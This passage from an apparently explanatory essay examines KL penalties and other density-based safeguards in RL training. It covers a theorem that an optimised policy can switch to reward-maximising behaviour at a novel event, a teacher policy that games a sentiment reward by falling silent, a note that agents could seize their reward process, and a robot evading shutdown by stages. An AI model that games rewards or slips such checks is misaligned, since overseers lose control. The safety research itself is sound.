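The usual density penalty for a language model is a KL penalty, which charges the model for diverging from the version it had before reinforcement learning. If $\pi$ is the trained model and $p$ the base model, the divergence over a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token:

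$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big),$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. The ideal result is again the reweighted base model, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows for language models.

Suppose a class of texts, such as polite emails that ask the reader for a password, has probability $m$ under the base model. Sampling from the base model and keeping only texts in the class guarantees a text of this kind with the smallest possible KL divergence from the base model. Each remaining text becomes $1/m$ times as likely as before, so the divergence is exactly $\log(1/m)$.

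| Base probability of the class | Total KL, in nats | Per token, 500 tokens | Per token, 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 6.9 | 0.014 | 0.00014 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 0.028 | 0.00028 |
| One in a billion | 20.7 | 0.041 | 0.00041 |
| One in $10^{20}$ | 46.1 | 0.092 | 0.00092 |

If a model always chooses a kind of output that the base model produces once in a million attempts, its KL divergence from the base model is 13.8 nats, or 0.028 nats per token in a text of 500 tokens. Most of this divergence comes from the few tokens that commit the model to that kind of output. After that, continuing with the base model's own fluent prose adds none.

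This helps explain one commenter's impression, in the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, that the penalty works mostly sentence by sentence. The commenter thinks it prevents gibberish but hardly restrains long-term plans, so a model can still write beautiful paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking. The penalty formally covers the whole text, but gibberish can add several nats to it at every token, whereas a bad plan in good English may add a dozen nats once.

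The penalty's weight $\beta$ determines whether the reward from such a plan outweighs the penalty. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) derives the ideal result of training for image models when the reward is either 0 or 1, and the same result holds for text. Training multiplies the odds of producing a rewarded output by $e^{1/\beta}$, so no output can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was. If a behaviour has a base probability of one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 1 and everything else 0, its probability rises to about 2% with $\beta = 0.1$ and to 99.999% with $\beta = 0.04$.

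Picking the best of $N$ samples is much more restrictive for realistic values of $N$, because its KL divergence from the base model is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$. For 16 samples, this bound is 1.8 nats. Reaching 13.8 nats would take about 2.7 million samples per answer.

### KL budgets in recent training runs

Published training runs often use a small weight or none. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports weights of 0.04 in controlled experiments and 0.001 when training a language model on school mathematics problems. The 0.04 weight penalised divergence from the version of the model that had just generated the training data, not from a trusted starting point, and was meant to keep training stable. Without it, the error rate rose during training when the reward came only at the end of a task.

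Measured divergences can be large compared with the values in the table. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), KL divergence from the reference model grew from 0.013 to 0.084 during a successful training run on school mathematics, but reached only 0.003 in a run on harder problems that barely changed the model. The paper recommends checking for growing divergence as an early sign that training is having an effect. If 0.084 is an average per token, as training logs usually report, the total divergence over a 500-token answer is 42 nats. That is about three times the divergence from always doing something that the reference model does with a probability of one in a million.

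*LoGRA* (2026) sets an explicit KL divergence budget for each update, which falls from 0.0002 to 0.00002 over 300 updates. These budgets do not fix the total distance from the base model, because that also depends on the directions of the updates. Near the starting point, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, so ten updates of 0.0002 would add up to about 0.02 if they all went in the same direction, compared with 0.002 if their directions were unrelated.

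Other developers drop the penalty. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to vary how long it reasons, and sets the penalty's weight to zero because the base model rarely answers quickly or stops early, so a penalty would discourage the behaviour the training is meant to produce. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits the penalty because two GPUs did not have enough memory for both the model and a reference copy. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), recent large-scale runs also succeed without an explicit penalty. The paper regards the penalty as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the reward.

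Many of these runs reward answers that a program can check, which gives fewer false rewards than a learned reward model does. Reinforcement learning also tends to stay fairly close to the base model, even without an explicit constraint. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that training on a model's own outputs favours solutions with low KL divergence from the base model, and that this divergence predicts how much of its earlier skills the model forgets. The sparse changes that the Qwen team measured fit this pattern. However, a tendency to make small changes protects less well than a limit on their size, particularly if a few tokens are enough to change a plan.

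There is no agreed safe level of KL divergence. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained three sizes of one model family with a reward for varied output instead of a KL penalty. Similar divergences led to severe over-optimisation at 2.8 billion parameters but to no immediate collapse at 1 billion or 6.9 billion. Raising the weight of the KL penalty is not a reliable fix either. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that standard weights let a model discard useful ways of reasoning, while a weight of 1.0 penalised good and bad changes alike.

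### Why an imitator cannot rule out the unthinkable

A large budget would matter less if the base model gave almost no probability to things that a trustworthy person would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a careful imitator cannot guarantee this in new situations.

Their argument starts from an asymmetry in KL divergence. Suppose a person never sends money to strangers, and a model trained to imitate this person gives that action a probability of one in a million. The person's behaviour is then only 0.000001 nats from the model's, so the imitation is excellent. A policy that always sends the money is 13.8 nats from the model but infinitely far from the person. Training makes the person's divergence from the model small, and the penalty limits the policy's divergence from the model, but neither limits the policy's divergence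 from the person.

More data can let the imitator learn to rule out the action in familiar situations, but the main theorem concerns situations with no precedent. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the person's behaviour and gives a model whose program is $L$ bits long a prior weight of $2^{-L}$. This method, known as Solomonoff induction, gives simpler models more initial weight.

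Any program that predicts the person well can be given an extra instruction to behave as before until event $E$ happens, then do whatever earns the most reward. The original and altered programs make identical predictions until $E$, so evidence from before $E$ cannot change their relative weight. If the instruction adds $\Delta$ bits, the altered program keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. When $E$ first happens, the imitator must therefore give at least that much weight to reward-maximising behaviour. Switching to this behaviour adds at most $\Delta \log 2$ nats to an optimised policy's divergence from the imitator, however long the behaviour continues. (The paper divides by $\log 2$ instead, which gives a looser bound that still holds.) If $\Delta$ were 20, the behaviour would have a weight of about one in a million and would add at most 13.9 nats.

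The length of the added instruction is

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi) + d,$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something. The terms cover the reward function $U$, the event $E$, and a number that combines the target level of reward $v$ with the imitator's probability $\xi$ for the history so far. The constant $d$ covers the code that searches for a good policy. The result depends on several assumptions:

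- The base model is the ideal Bayesian imitator, which no computer can run exactly.
- The event has never happened before and is simple to describe, as is the reward function.
- The KL budget covers the rest of the agent's life, and not each token separately.
- The optimiser is capable enough to find the policy that the proof constructs.

Cohen and colleagues rely on other work for the claim that a near-maximal reward is harmful, which the theorem does not prove. That work argues that a very capable agent could get the most reward by seizing control of the process that awards it.

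They do not calculate $\Delta$ for a realistic case, and it could be large. An instruction of 1,000 bits would require up to 693 nats, so a limit of 20 nats might well exclude the behaviour. But an allowance of 0.01 nats per token would reach 693 nats after 69,300 tokens, which a long-running agent could produce in a single task. The theorem is therefore most worrying for agents that run for a long time under a per-token allowance.

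More training data helps very slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

### A teacher that falls silent

To test part of the argument, the researchers trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and served as the base model. The reward was the positivity of the student's replies, which a separate sentiment model rated from 0 to 1. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. An ordinary per-token penalty was hard to tune, because the policy either learned nothing or found a rewarding strategy and was no longer restrained by the penalty. The researchers therefore built a network that could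 not exceed a fixed total budget of 10 or 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also gave empty replies, which the sentiment model scored as a neutral 0.5. The policy used much of its budget at the start to establish this silence, and continuing it used almost none. It also changed from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the policy moved towards the same pattern with moderate success. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained base model's conversations as better than the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat policy's in 89%.

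The budgets were tight compared with those of other training runs. A budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens is 0.078 nats per token, slightly less than the 0.084 in *Closing the Loop*, if that figure is also per token. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, despite the smaller budget per token, which is good evidence that designers should track the total divergence.

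The experiment is weaker evidence for the theory behind it. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a real teacher would keep silent in even one in 22,000 (about $e^{10}$) such conversations, and conclude that Mixtral assigns too much probability to simple behaviour that people would not show. But web text also contains broken transcripts and blank templates, so Mixtral may have learned silence from its data. The researchers also acknowledge that being optimal is not what made silence simple, so the experiment does not test the claim that the best strategies for earning reward have short descriptions.

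In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator of humans, without further optimisation, would very probably not take control of humanity, because no human has ever done so and an imitator that did would be imitating them poorly. This is compatible with the theorem, because an optimiser can reliably produce a behaviour that appears in only one in a million samples from the imitator.

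### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy replaces the average over possible models of the person with a minimum. The pessimistic imitator keeps the models that the evidence supports well enough, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives both 0.5, the minimums are 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 0.8. In the remaining 20% of cases, the imitator asks a person what to do.

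If the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A limit on divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person, and the system still cannot take an action that the person would never take. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The requests for help also become rarer, since the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time.

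Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for language. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. They also expect the method to limit performance, because it penalises actions that no person would think of.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong, discussing the paper by Cohen and colleagues, disagreed about how far the problem extends. One suggested that anyone who can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation can probably also extrapolate normal behaviour to it. Another replied that rewards generalise further. For example, a person might gladly reward a cure for malaria even if it took some steps they would never have taken themselves. If so, a strict penalty would do the most harm on the problems where people most want new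 ideas.

One commenter compared the silent teacher to an adversarial image and suggested applying the penalty to summaries of the text as well as to its tokens. This could help because "the teacher said nothing all lesson" is an odd summary. But if a fixed procedure turns texts into summaries, the KL divergence between two distributions of summaries cannot exceed the divergence between the corresponding distributions of texts. A summary penalty would therefore need a larger weight, or a separate model of summaries that is better at recognising odd ones. The commenter noted that the idea would need testing.

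### Penalising the states that an agent reaches

An agent that uses tools or controls equipment changes its surroundings, and the effects of small differences in its actions can accumulate. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated patient who needs insulin. The reward includes the cost of insulin, so the optimised policy gives slightly less of it. Each action is much like the base policy's, but the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range.

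They therefore recommend penalising changes in the *occupancy measure*, the distribution of states and actions that the agent encounters over time. They also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_p) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_p(s,a)} - 1\right],$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_p$ are the occupancy measures of the optimised and base policies. The formula uses the ratio of the two probabilities where KL uses its logarithm. For a policy that is always in a region where the base policy spends a millionth of its time, the KL divergence is 13.8 and the chi-squared divergence is about a million.

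The chi-squared version comes with a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between the reward being optimised and the true reward in states that the base policy visits. Let $\Delta U$ and $\Delta V$ be the optimised policy's gains in these two rewards, measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

$$\Delta V \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta U - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

If the correlation is 0.9, a policy that is always in the one-in-a-million region needs an apparent gain of 436 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any real improvement. A policy that spends 0.1% of its time there and otherwise behaves like the base policy needs only 0.44.

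Laidlaw and colleagues tested both changes in five settings. The table gives the median true reward, and higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Blood sugar (thousands) | Chatbot | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
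| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| States and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The blood sugar results support the main argument best. Penalising actions alone gave no improvement over the base policy, whereas penalising states and actions gave most of the improvement that training on the true reward did. In the pandemic simulation, every method fell far short of what was possible. The figures are for the best penalty weight in each case, which a designer who cannot measure the true reward would have trouble finding.

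The chatbot column has no separate results for penalising states and actions, because the two penalties coincide when a conversation has a single turn. The whole reply is then one action, and the agent never has to deal with its consequences. The column's last entry is missing because the researchers did not train on the chatbot's "true" reward. That reward was itself a larger reward model, and they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference between penalising states and actions to matter for language agents that hold long conversations or use tools. A contributor to the forum discussion of KL penalties similarly thought that training should limit changes in outcomes instead of actions.

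Occupancy measures are harder to compute than token probabilities. The method trains a discriminator network to tell the optimised policy's states from the base policy's, and uses its output to estimate the ratio of their occupancy measures. The optimiser may exploit errors in this network, as it would in any learned penalty, although regularly retraining the network on the optimiser's latest behaviour should help. The guarantee also requires that the base policy can reach every state the optimised policy visits. A single state that the base policy cannot reach makes the divergence infinite, whether that state is disastrous or harmless.

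### Denoising a language model's activations

Denoisers can still be useful for language if they work on a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token. These numbers are continuous, so adding Gaussian noise to them makes sense. Researchers already edit activations to change a model's behaviour, a technique called steering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes finding a direction associated with a trait, such as flattery, and adding a multiple of it at every token. Large edits push the activations away from their usual values, and the text becomes repetitive or incoherent.

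In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on one billion activations from the middle layer of a language model. To repair an edited activation, they mix it half and half with noise and then remove the noise in 20 steps, much as DiffPure does with attacked images. The process keeps most of the content, since applying it to unedited activations raised an eight-billion-parameter model's prediction loss by only 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for breaking activations into interpretable parts.

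The repair made the text more fluent at the same steering strength. The improvement grew with the size of the diffusion model and the amount of training, and the gap between the model's loss and the lowest achievable loss halved with every 60-fold increase in computation. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found the same underlying problem in a different test, where steering in a straight line led to predictions unlike those in the data. Following the curved path of real activations reduced the error.

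An experiment by Luo and colleagues shows that familiar activations are not necessarily safe. They steered a model towards an "evil" persona, with and without using a denoiser to repair the activations. At the same fluency, the repair let them use a steering strength of 3.0 instead of 2.0. The denoiser made the activations look more natural, which made it easier to produce coherent malicious text. Using the denoiser's error as a density penalty would discourage broken text but not necessarily harmful text.

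The diffusion model also treats each token's activation separately. An activation can carry information about earlier text, so the method has some access to context, but it doesn't model how activations follow one another. An unusual sequence of individually ordinary activations could therefore go undetected, as the 1,000 payments do when the windows are short.

### When the familiarity model generalises

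The forum discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* includes a proposed safeguard for a factory robot. An autoencoder would try to compress each camera image, and the robot would stop if too much of the image could not be compressed. If the robot opened an emergency exit while chasing a dropped part, the sight of daylight and sky would trigger a shutdown.

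Another contributor replied that "off-distribution" may be the wrong concept. Suppose the factory installs a new machine with its own AI, and the robot has never worked alongside one. The autoencoder may compress the image well, because it has learned to represent machines in general, but the robot's goals could still generalise badly. The safeguard works only if the autoencoder compresses poorly the same situations that the robot handles wrongly, and nothing in the autoencoder's training ensures that.

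This objection applies especially to language, because almost every paragraph is new and a density estimate that did not generalise would reject it. A language model is useful as a reference because it gives reasonable probabilities to sentences it has never seen, but those probabilities depend on assumptions about which differences from the data matter. Two models could fit the same data equally well and give different probabilities to a new plan, and the data would not settle which was right.

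The first contributor also suggested checking the consequences of the robot's actions. The robot would predict its next sensor readings, add up its prediction errors over time and stop if the total became unusually high. This could detect a new machine that behaved unexpectedly, though only after the robot had begun to interact with it. Engineers could add such cases to the training data, but the contributor wanted a person to approve each addition. Otherwise the robot might leave the factory in stages, stopping at each unfamiliar scene, training on it and continuing.
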